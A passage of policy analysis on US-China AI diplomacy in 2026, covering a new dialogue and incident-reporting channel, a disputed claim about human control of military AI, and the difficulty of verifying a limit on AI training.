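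The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

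Neither government has announced a limit on training, computing or subsidies. A channel for reporting incidents could still be useful if it builds trust, which Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest may have to come before any stop. But each side would learn only about the other's accidents, not its progress. To enforce a speed limit, each government would need to detect violations by the other within weeks, since three months of undetected work could change who leads. Inspectors could see large data centres and measure their electricity use fairly easily, but it would be much harder to tell whether the chips inside were serving customers or training the next model.
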